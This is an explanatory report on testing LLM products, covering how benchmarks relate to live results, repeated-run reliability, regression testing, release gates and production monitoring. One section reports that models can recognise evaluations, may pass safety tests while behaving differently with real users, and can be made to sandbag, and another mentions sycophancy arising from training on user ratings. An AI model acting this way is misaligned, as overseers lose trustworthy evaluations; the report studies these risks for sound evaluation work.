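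Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from Upworthy, a website that used A/B tests to choose its headlines. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was the share of people who clicked. After the correction for noise, differences in clarity explained 2.3% of the variance in clicks. The measurements were fairly precise, so the percentage is probably low because clarity and clicks are different things. Releasing a headline without an A/B test would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 cases still needed a test.

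### Comparisons with live results

Four studies of working products had more varied results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers Meta's chatbot. The next two cover customer-support agents at Nubank, a bank with over 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares test results with customer satisfaction, and *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations with real ones. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) covers a Microsoft tool that suggests edits while a programmer types.

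| Product | Offline measure | Live measure | Sample | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot | Predicted "love" reactions on 10,000 fixed prompts | Actual "love" reactions | 10 model versions | Correlation of 0.95 |
| Nubank's card-delivery agent | Failure rate on five criteria | Customer satisfaction | 11 versions | Strong, no coefficient given |
| The same agent | Failure rate in simulated conversations | Failure rate in real conversations | 4 versions | High |
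| GitHub Copilot | Five benchmarks | Suggestions shown, accepted, dismissed and kept | 20 candidates | Mixed, none significant after correction |

The result from Meta is strong evidence that a fixed set of prompts can predict a live outcome. Ten versions is a small sample, but a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. However, the scorer differs greatly from those in a general suite. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples from the chatbot's users, some of whom had put a heart on a reply, so it had learned from the outcome it was meant to predict.

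They also warn against relying on it alone, because it mainly captures a positive tone. When they trained a model to score highly on it, the rate of hearts rose by up to 28% in an A/B test, but the offline score for helpfulness fell. Giving hearts too much weight in training could also produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". A measure that predicts user behaviour well can stop doing so once developers train models to maximise it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a similar case, in which training on users' ratings also played a part.

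Gupta and colleagues wrote their tests for one job, helping customers whose bank card had not arrived. Language models judged whether the agent had, for example, checked the delivery data or failed to reissue a card. The two versions that improved most on these offline tests, by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains in customer satisfaction, about 37 points. The satisfaction score was the share of customers who would recommend the service minus the share who were unhappy. A version that improved little on the tests had almost no gain in satisfaction.

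The first of those versions could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person, while later ones could track a delivery and order a new card. A correlation across such large differences doesn't show that the tests could detect the effect of a reworded prompt, but it supports using the tests as a first filter. Nubank used them this way, then ran A/B tests on the promising versions.

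Alcobaça and colleagues screened more widely by having a language model play the customers. They tried 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations, then A/B tested one that used an open-weight model. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly. The evidence that simulated scores match real ones is weaker. Both sets of scores ranked four versions in the same order, but unrelated scores would do so one time in 24. The comparison also used the same automatic judges for simulated and real conversations, so it can't show whether the judges agree with customers.

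At GitHub, benchmark scores poorly predicted which candidate models developers would like. Gong and colleagues analysed two phases of development separately and found that total scores on one benchmark of editing scenarios had rank correlations of only 0.25 and 0.05 with accepted suggestions, but 0.84 and 0.60 with dismissed ones. Higher-scoring models may have made more suggestions. Scores on an adapted version of HumanEval, a programming test, had correlations of 0.07 to 0.36 with the amount of suggested code that developers accepted and kept.

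The benchmarks may still be useful despite these weak results. Each phase had at most ten experiments, and with ten, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significant, even without correcting for multiple tests. The team had also used offline tests to choose candidates, and correlations tend to be weaker among systems that have all passed a filter. Gong and colleagues found a set of 19 known failure cases useful for screening, even though its score barely correlated with live results.

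Their experiments also show how much depends on the rest of the product. With the model held fixed, hiding suggestions that a developer had already ignored reduced dismissals by 22.4%. The final model on its own increased dismissals by 12.2% compared with the previous system. Combined with four changes to the editor software, including hiding ignored suggestions, it reduced them by 10.1%, although this reduction was not significant after correction. A benchmark of the model alone would have given the same score with or without the editor changes. According to *Reality Check* (2025), arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they don't account for how people use and act on AI output.

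All three strong correlations come from tests made for a particular product. None of the four teams compared a broad suite like HELM with live results, and the nearest equivalent, the adapted HumanEval, had little predictive value. A good score on a general suite is therefore a reason to try a model in a product, but weak evidence that a small change will help its users.

### What an average hides

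Two assistants can get the same score but fail on different requests. If 5% of the requests to a bank's assistant are reports of fraud, an assistant that fails all of those and handles everything else perfectly scores 95%, the same as one that fails one request in 20 at random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated runs. If an agent always fails the same tasks, developers can find and fix them or send them to a person, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time.

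The average is also a poor guide to how often a product will succeed several times in a row. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If instead the product always fails on the same 10% of requests and always succeeds on the rest, 90% of customers who repeat one request five times get five successes. The real figure for repeated requests lies between 59% and 90%, and the pass rate from a single run can't show where.

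*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how much consistency matters for current models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four variants in a group four times.

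The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires all 16 answers to be right, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. The stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Some of the wider gap came from refusals. Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of the time, but that lowered its stricter score by 4.4 points.

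In these results, the independence assumption held much better across variants of a question than across repeated tries at the same variant. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time, so if its answers were independent, all 16 (four tries at each of four variants) would be right 49% of the time (0.956¹⁶). They were all right 80.5% of the time, mainly because the model tended to fail the same variant repeatedly. All four tries at a single variant succeeded 93.8% of the time. If the variants were independent of each other, all four would succeed 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴), which is not far below the actual 80.5%.

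A team limited to four runs per task may therefore learn more from running four versions of the task once each than from running one version four times. If failures were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would succeed on all four versions about 84% of the time (0.956⁴), compared with 93.8% for four repeats of one version.

Error rates on ordinary simple requests are probably lower than these, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it. The standard is also strict by human measures. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether they could answer correctly 16 times in a row.

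Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, extended the idea to agents that use tools. They defined 12 metrics in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs.
- Robustness covers how much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
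- Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it is right.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm results.

The metrics are meant to be separate from accuracy. For example, if an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36.

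The first results covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, and the later conference version of the study covers 15. The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team had removed 24 other τ-bench tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times, and further runs added reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate tool faults.

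Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, while the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents' confidence matched their success noticeably better over time, and they broke fewer rules. Consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

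These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one agent program, and another program could behave differently. The overall score also depends on how Rabanser and colleagues weighted the metrics. They left safety out of the score because an average can hide a rare but disastrous mistake. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds, which a customer would take more seriously than a badly formatted reply.

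How reliable a product needs to be depends on who checks its work. According to Princeton University's comment, an agent with 90% accuracy may suit a job where a person reviews the output, but not one where it acts alone. For example, a programmer can reject a bad suggestion, but if an agent issues a wrong refund on its own, the customer may not notice until the bank statement arrives.

### Models that recognise tests

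Safety scores can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model acts on the knowledge, but Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a model deliberately underperform on chosen tests (sandbagging).

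A model that recognises a safety test can pass it by refusing a harmful request, even if it would comply with a similar request from a real user. Running the test more often or adding more items of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. Items that closely resemble real requests, including those drawn from real traffic, should be harder to recognise as tests. Whether a model recognises the test matters less for ordinary tasks, because a model usually can't show an ability it doesn't have.

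A rising safety score can mislead. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise strongly with general capability, so a company can present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. A team that replaces its model and sees a better safety score would still need to check for the particular harms its product could cause before relaxing its filters.

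## How does regression testing differ from running a benchmark suite?

A benchmark score estimates how good a system is. A regression test has the narrower purpose of finding what a change has broken. In ordinary software, each test runs part of the program on a fixed input and compares the result with a fixed expected output. If a test passed yesterday and fails today, the latest change almost certainly caused the failure, so the developer knows which lines to look at.

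That reasoning assumes the program gives the same output every time. Suppose a language-model agent passes an item 80% of the time both before and after a change. It has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of passing in the old run and failing in the new one. Across fifty such items, about eight would look like regressions even though nothing had broken.

A result can be partly correct, so the number of regressions also depends on what the team counts as a pass. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced an older document search method with three newer ones. One of their tests was HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one passage to answer. The new methods failed on 1.9% to 2.4% of the questions that the old method had handled if finding any relevant passage counted as success, and on 12.3% to 17.3% if success required finding all the relevant passages.

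Finally, as She and Lin pointed out, developers can't tell from a change which items it will affect. *CASPER* reports that the share of SWE-bench Verified problems a coding agent solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6% after it got new instructions about submitting its work. The main changes were a new name for the submission command and a ban on further work after submission. Some of that drop may be chance, since identical runs of other coding agents on the same problems have differed by up to 6 points, but few developers would have expected a new command name to matter at all.

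### An early study of toxicity detection

Ma and colleagues studied these difficulties in 2023 with a common task, deciding whether a text is toxic. They tried four prompts on five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, using 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site for software projects. They treated every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update, which gave ten updates and 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset.

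Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations (58.8%), and by more than 5 points in 33 of those. The table shows the accuracy of three of the prompts on Civil Comments.

| Model | Released | Simple instruction | Detailed instruction | Simple instruction with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 80.3% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 86.2% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
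| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | 76.7% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | June 2023 | 67.1% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 68.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

The detailed prompt was best on the first four models but fell almost 9 points behind on the fifth. The update from March to June 2023 hurt the simple prompt and helped the one with examples. Developers who used the general name gpt-3.5-turbo got that update automatically. A test result therefore applies to a combination of prompt and model, and Ma and colleagues recommend recording the versions of both.

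Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Even among the 33 combinations whose accuracy rose, 29 had at least one correct prediction become wrong. Random variation explains only some of these regressions, because 63.8% of them were on texts where the model showed no uncertainty over 20 repeated runs.

The regressions also clustered, with 90% of those on GitHub occurring on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. Because of such clusters, Ma and colleagues recommend testing slices of the data and allowing for random variation in each.

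The study covers one task and models that are now obsolete. Accuracy is also an odd measure for Civil Comments, because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, more than any combination of model and prompt in the study. The low scores mostly mean that models called harmless comments toxic, which would still be a serious fault in a moderation tool.

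### Negative flips

Suppose the team behind the analytics agent edits a prompt and re-runs its 519 items. It finds 30 negative flips (new failures) and 32 new passes. The score rises by 2/519, or 0.4 percentage points, so a benchmark report would show a slight improvement. But 5.8% of the items passed before and now fail. If the old version passed 363 items (70%), the new one fails 8.3% of those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calculates the rate the second way, as a share of the old version's passes, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

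A release process can use the flips directly. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a pipeline for improving agents in which a gate promotes or discards each candidate based on the lists of newly failing and newly passing examples.

Even a very large improvement can include negative flips. Irankhah and Arif compared BM25, a long-established method that matches keywords, with a neural search model called E5 on 3,452 questions. BM25 returned a relevant passage in its top ten results for 1,600 questions, and E5 did so for 2,959. E5 fixed 1,422 of BM25's failures but failed on 63 questions that BM25 had handled. Small adjustments to BM25's own settings broke 20 questions in one case and 23 in another, so even routine tuning can make some users lose an answer they used to get.

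Flips do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of request. *CASPER* divided the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified into slices and counted how many got worse after four changes to a coding agent.

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
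| New submission instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

These counts probably overstate the damage. The slices have only 5 to 19 problems, and a single extra failure makes a slice count as worse. The method also groups problems that the old version almost always solved or almost always failed. A slice that starts at 100% can only stay level or fall, so rerunning the old version would also make some slices look worse. A team can avoid this by defining slices by subject or risk before it sees any results.

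### When a flip is only noise

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested how many flips between two models are real by asking small versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Cacioli used a rule from clinical psychology for judging whether a patient's change exceeds the questionnaire's measurement error. A question counted as reliably changed if its share of correct answers differed between the models by more than 1.96 standard errors.

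Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, from 37.0% to 38.6%, while performance reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably declined on 10.3%. Cacioli compared this with the usual method of one run per model at a temperature of 0. The single runs showed 329 changed outcomes, of which 83 (25%) were not reliable changes. They also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, because the chance of a correct answer had changed but the single-run result had not.

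The true share of noise may be higher than 25%. Cacioli used one standard error for all questions, so a move from five correct answers in ten to three counted as reliable. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten tries will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. But many of the changes were much larger, with a median of five answers in ten, and chance would rarely produce changes that large.

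A product team can separate real flips from noise more cheaply than by running everything ten times:

1. Run the old version twice and count the negative flips between the two runs. This is the number to expect when nothing has changed.
2. If the new version has clearly more, run both versions five more times on the flipped items only.
3. Leave the original runs out of the comparison, because the team picked these items for their results in those runs.

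For 30 flips, the second step takes 300 trials (five per item on each version), fewer than one full run of 519 items. If the old version still passes an item all five times and the new version fails it all five times, the change caused the failure.

### Updates that break less

Researchers have tried to train models so that updates cause fewer negative flips. Much of this work concerns image classifiers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, because each old category then wins by a smaller margin and a slight shift can change the answer.

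*MUSCLE* (2024) applies the idea to language models by training an adapter, a small add-on to the new model, to keep the old model's correct answers. Negative flips fell by 40% on multiple-choice tests and 27% on summarisation. A company that reaches its model only through an API usually can't use this method, because training the adapter requires access to the model itself.

Another approach is to keep the old model available and send risky requests back to it. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of such requests, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. They tested six updates of open models on six benchmarks and found that no sign worked best everywhere. Confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two models helped more with code and hard maths.

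In three test cases, they then sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. The net gain was clear in only one, at 1.8 points, or about three of 164 programming problems. In the other two, the old model also got some requests wrong that the new model would have answered correctly. This approach also requires paying to run two models.

Search software is easier to protect from regressions. Irankhah and Arif merged the rankings from BM25 and E5, which cut the number of previously successful questions that failed from 63 to 12. The merge also reduced the net gain in questions with a relevant passage from 1,359 to 997. Whether keeping 51 old successes is worth giving up several hundred new ones depends on which questions they are.

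### Contracts and risk categories

Counting flips gives every item equal weight, but a wrong refund matters more than a clumsy summary. Chishti and colleagues propose that the company using a model write down its product's needs as a production contract, a set of behavioural rules with measurable thresholds. The company has to do this itself because providers don't specify how their models will behave. A provider may promise better coding in its release notes, for example, without mentioning the exact JSON format that a billing program requires.

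The team then groups its test items by risk, such as security or formatting, and scores each group separately. It runs every item several times and records the model and prompt versions with the results. If a group misses its threshold, the team can change the prompt, switch to a fallback or delay the update, and then test again.

Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, covering authentication, data validation and structured output. Database and authentication code stayed stable, but structured output varied. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next.

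The trial shows that grouping tests by risk can reveal problems that an average would hide, but it is weak evidence about updates. The seven models include small and large ones, so some differences are between products rather than versions of one product. Chishti and colleagues used Claude's website, which doesn't show exact model versions. They suggest that a silent change to the service caused the encoding test to fail, but random variation could explain the failure equally well. They also acknowledge that they had no way to check whether their prompts covered the important risks.

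A contract may also specify what kind of action a product should take. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper without experiments, propose a simple statistic for changes of this kind:

*D* = the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different types of outcome

The types might be answering, declining, passing the request to a person, or authorising an action. Suppose a bank's assistant passes 60 of 500 test requests to a person both before and after an update, but it now answers 25 of the original 60 itself and passes on 25 others instead. The total is the same, but *D* is 50/500, or 10%.

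The calculation needs no answer key, so a team can apply it to unlabelled requests. But Abbas and colleagues stress that a value of *D* above zero isn't a failure in itself, since the new choices may be better, and that *D* misses any change in what an answer says. *D* is mainly useful for picking out requests that someone should read. A team would also need to measure *D* between two runs of the same version, because random variation alone can make it positive.

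### A release gate, step by step

A release gate combines these checks into a decision. For the analytics agent, it could work like this:

1. Confirm that every test ran and every grader returned a valid result.
2. Run the required cases, such as refusing to show one employee another's salary, several times each. Block the release if any trial fails.
3. Compare each slice with the old version and with a fixed minimum.
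4. Compare the overall pass rate with the old version's, allowing for noise.
5. Retest the negative flips and read those that remain.
6. Release the change, block it, or send it to a person to decide.

The first step is to prevent missing results from counting as success. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate that an Italian consulting firm uses with its clients for products that retrieve documents. If a grader returns an invalid score, the gate sends the case to a person. Certain critical failures, such as leaked personal data, block a release even if someone has mistakenly set that check to report only.

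For required cases, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires the agent to pass every one of three to five trials, because a forbidden action in one trial of five would still be a breach in production. This catches frequent breaches much better than rare ones. An agent that breaks a rule 10% of the time will still pass all five trials 59% of the time. Requiring every trial to pass also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly fails 0.2% of trials, 50 required cases with five trials each will block a good release 39% of the time. Required cases therefore need exact checks where possible, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool.

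A fixed minimum is not enough for the slices. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed an in-house marketing assistant through 38 test runs and more than 20 releases in four weeks. The gate had minimums for task success (80%), keeping context (90%), safety (95%) and citing evidence (80%), and a limit of 15 seconds on the 95th percentile of response times. It rejected two builds, both of which it would have approved without the evidence requirement. But task success was normally 92% to 95%, so a fall to 81% would have met the minimum, while a comparison with the previous version would have caught it.

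Zeloni and colleagues allow for noise by estimating the probability that the new version is worse by more than 3 points. They turn each version's passes and failures into a range of plausible pass rates, draw many pairs of values, and count how often the new version's rate is lower by more than that margin. By default, a probability of at least 80% blocks the release, and one between 50% and 80% sends it to a person. A fall from 70% to 65% on 519 items gives a probability of about 75%, so a person would decide.

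They treat the two runs as independent and call this the cautious choice, but in this example it makes the gate more lenient. If 10% of the items changed outcome, a paired calculation would give about 93% and block the release.

### Missed regressions and false blocks

A stricter gate lets fewer bad changes through but blocks more harmless ones. In simulations with 20 to 200 items, Zeloni and colleagues' stricter settings released 22.2% to 35.1% of candidates that were worse than the old version, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for a naive gate, but held back 23.8% to 48.6% of those that were no different. With so few items, no threshold can make both kinds of error rare.

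The problem is worse for slices. Suppose a slice has 40 items, and chance alone makes 5% of them newly fail and 5% newly pass on each run. A real regression raises the newly failing share to 15%, which lowers the slice's score by 10 points. The table shows roughly how three possible rules would perform.

| Block if the slice loses at least | False alarm in one slice | False alarm in any of ten slices | Real 10-point drop caught |
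|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 22% | 92% | 82% |
| 3 passes | 10% | 65% | 71% |
| 5 passes | 1% | 12% | 43% |

If the team re-runs both versions on any slice that loses at least three passes, and blocks the release only if that slice loses at least three again, the chance of a false alarm in any of ten slices falls to about 10%. The gate still catches about half of the real drops.

A third outcome besides pass and fail is also useful. In *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, a test can be inconclusive, in which case a person reviews the release. A person also reviews it if the tests cover too little of the agent's behaviour, even if they all pass. Getting a conclusive result can be expensive, since testing 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs.

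The right balance between false alarms and missed regressions depends on the risk. A false alarm that blocks a release wastes some engineering time, while a missed regression could cost a customer money. A team could accept more false alarms on test cases about payments than on those about writing style. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends deciding in advance which results block a release and which only require a review, since otherwise even good tests may not affect what the team does.

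### General suites and the operator's own cases

A general suite can supply some of the tests for this gate. It has many items, tested scoring rules and ready-made subsets, such as languages or school subjects, that a small team could not write for itself. It is most useful when the team replaces the model, because the new model may be worse at tasks nobody thought to test. The team should run the items through the whole product, not just the model. A large drop in the score is a good reason to pause and investigate, but a small drop is a poor reason to block a release because the affected items may be unlike anything users ask.

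A benchmark suite can't supply the required cases because they depend on operator rules that the suite's creators don't know, such as which employees may see salary data, when a refund needs approval, or which format the billing program accepts. Maiorano drew test cases from employees' use of the product, problems found in internal trials, and deliberate attacks by the developers. The collection grew from 59 cases to 133.

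Past failures are especially valuable as tests, but they can be hard to reproduce. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that re-running an agent rarely repeats the original sequence of events, because the model's output varies and the data its tools read has since changed. It proposes recording each model call and tool call during use. To test a fix, developers run the new code at chosen points and take everything else from the recording.

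In a trial with six recorded failures, a full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row without calling the model. The tests made from these recordings failed without the fix, and passed with the fix and after harmless edits. Replay makes tests of the code around the model as repeatable as ordinary software tests. It can't show how a new model would respond, because the recorded replies came from the old one. To test a new model, the team still has to run the case live several times.

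## What does monitoring of live use add, and what can it not replace?

A team can turn a failure into a regression test only after someone has noticed it. Monitoring can expose failures that no test author imagined. It also covers far more requests than a test suite does, which matters most when failures are rare.

### Rare failures

Suppose a product fails badly on one request in 1,000, and its 519 test items resemble its users' requests. The chance that a test run misses the problem is 0.999⁵¹⁹, or about 60%. If the product gets 100,000 requests a day, about 100 of them will fail this way.

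| Requests examined | Example | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 519 | One run of the benchmark | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1% of a day's traffic | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% of a day's traffic | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| 100,000 | All of a day's traffic | 100 | Practically zero |

Even a perfect score on 519 items is weak evidence about rare failures. It gives 95% confidence only that the product fails on less than about 0.58% of similar requests, which at 100,000 requests a day would still allow about 580 failures a day.

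If the failure occurs at random, running the suite 11 times a day has a 99.7% chance of showing it at least once. But if the product fails only on requests about an unusual type of account, and none of the 519 items involves such an account, no number of runs will reveal the problem. Once the team knows about it, a few new items will test for it faster than waiting for customers to ask about those accounts.

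The team also has to recognise the 100 failures among 99,900 good answers. Suppose an LLM judge reads every answer, flags 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers. It produces 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. If the failure rate then doubles, the number of flags rises only from 1,089 to 1,178. A team that saves money by judging a random 1,000 answers a day would expect about 11 flags a day before the doubling and 12 after.

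Exact checks work much better where they are possible. For example, a rule that looks for refunds above a permitted limit might catch 90% of the failures and wrongly flag one good answer in 10,000. In 100,000 answers with 100 failures, that would give 90 correct flags and about 10 false ones. People can judge subtler mistakes, but they are slow. At the same failure rate, someone who reads one answer a minute for eight hours gets through 480 and has a 62% chance of seeing no failures.

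### Monitoring methods and their blind spots

Input drift statistics compare recent requests with those from an earlier period. To calculate a common one, the population stability index, a team sorts both sets of requests into the same categories. If a category's share was *p* in the earlier period and is *q* now, the index is:

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q*/*p*)

Suppose reports of fraud rise from 5% to 15% of requests to a bank's assistant, questions about card deliveries fall from 40% to 30%, and everything else stays at 55%. The population stability index is then 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 mean little change and values above 0.25 mean a large one. An ordinary significance test is less useful here because, with so much data, even trivial changes are statistically significant. With 100,000 requests in each period, a rise in fraud reports from 5.0% to 5.3% would be about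 three standard errors.

The index can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but it doesn't measure the quality of the product's answers. It would probably have missed all seven faults that OpenAI and Anthropic described, because the requests stayed the same when the products changed. It would also miss a change in the facts if users kept asking the same questions.

LLM judges can score a sample of live answers, usually without a reference answer. A judge can check whether an answer is polite, complete and consistent with the documents the product retrieved. It often can't tell whether those documents are out of date, and it may make the same mistakes as the product if the two use similar models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams limit this risk. The judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts review the answers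 with low scores plus a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample helps them find errors that the judge is confident about.

User ratings, complaints and survey replies can reveal problems no test covers, such as an irritating tone, but the people who respond aren't typical. A participant in one of the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report said that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose 5% of users are dissatisfied, and 10% of them respond, compared with 2% of satisfied users. Then 21% of the responses will be negative, about four times the true share. The trend in negative responses may still be useful if people's willingness to respond stays constant.

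Users also can't report a fault they can't see. If an AI system ranked a founder's pitch lower because of her university, she would see only a rejection. Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern that incident reports may miss harm that is spread over thousands of people and invisible in any single case.

In a shadow run, a new version gets copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) recommend such studies to evaluate a system's output before anyone acts on it, in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*. Both versions answer the same requests, so the team can use paired tests. It can also look for requests on which the versions take different types of action, even without knowing which action is right.

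Shadow runs work less well for conversations and for agents that take actions. A customer's second message responds to the old version's first answer, so from then on the new version is continuing a conversation it didn't have. The team also has to block or simulate any action by the new version, or a customer might get two refunds. Because nobody sees the new answers, the run can't show how people would use them. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a person may treat an AI system's output as one piece of evidence among many or as a draft decision, and that an evaluation should consider the output's effect on the final decision.

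A gradual release gives the new version to a small share of users first and expands if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad update, but a small group may not reveal a rare problem. If 1% of traffic goes to the new version and that amounts to 1,000 requests on the first day, there is a 37% chance that a failure affecting one request in 1,000 won't occur that day. The first users may also be unrepresentative, especially if they are volunteers or employees.

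An A/B test is the best of these methods for showing that a change caused a difference in outcomes, because other events affect both groups of users alike. For the same reason, it can't detect a change that reaches both groups, such as an unannounced update by the model's provider.

A/B tests also need many users. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 89% with 80% power takes about 14,700 users in each group, if each makes one request. Detecting a doubling of a rare failure from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 in each group, even if the team recognises every failure. Most tests end within weeks, so they can miss slow effects, such as users gradually checking the product's answers less carefully.

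### When a live score falls but the system has not changed

The average score on live traffic depends on what people ask as well as on how well the product answers. Suppose a bank's assistant succeeds on 95% of questions about card deliveries and 70% of questions about disputed charges. If 80% of requests concern deliveries and 20% concern disputed charges, its overall success rate is 90%. If a billing error at a large shop raises the share of disputed charges to 40%, the success rate falls to 85%, even though the assistant answers both kinds of question as well as before.

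A change in the mix of requests can also hide a regression. If disputed charges fell to 10% of requests while the assistant got 2 points worse at both types of question, its live score would rise to 90.5%.

The team can correct for this by scoring each type of request separately and weighting the results by the old shares. In the first example, this gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%, so the score hasn't changed. But the correction works only if the categories capture what makes a request difficult. The new disputes might be harder than the old ones, which would lower the score for that category too.

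A fixed test avoids this problem because its items don't change when the users do. Comparing the two scores helps the team decide where to look:

| Live score | Score on fixed test | Likely explanations | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The system has changed | Recent updates by the team or the provider |
| Falls | Steady | Users' requests or the facts have changed, or the fault affects requests that the test doesn't cover | Live scores for each type of request |
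| Steady | Falls | The fault affects requests that are rare in live use, an easier mix of requests is hiding it, or the answer key is out of date | The newly failed items |

This comparison requires the scoring method to stay the same and the test items to go through the same servers and settings as users' requests. A team that uses an LLM judge can check whether its scoring has changed by regularly having it re-score the same set of saved answers.

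A steady score on the fixed test doesn't prove that nothing has changed, since a single run of 519 items would usually miss a 2-point drop.

### Missing answers, privacy and delay

Unlike test items, live requests don't come with an answer key or scoring rule. Rao and colleagues cite research that found correct answers for live data often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. Coding is an exception, because an agent can compile its program and run the tests. Pan and colleagues contrast coding with the work of an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval. Its developers learn about mistakes only from later consequences, such as financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. If a product makes 100 serious mistakes a day and the consequences take 30 days to appear, it will have made about 3,000 before anyone sees the first consequence.

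Privacy limits what a team can read. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the agents in use retrieved confidential data. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Removing names isn't always enough, since the time and details of an activity can identify a person. Tools that show only summaries of many conversations protect people better, but they hide the details an engineer needs to find a fault. A test suite written without user data, like the analytics agent's, avoids most of these problems.

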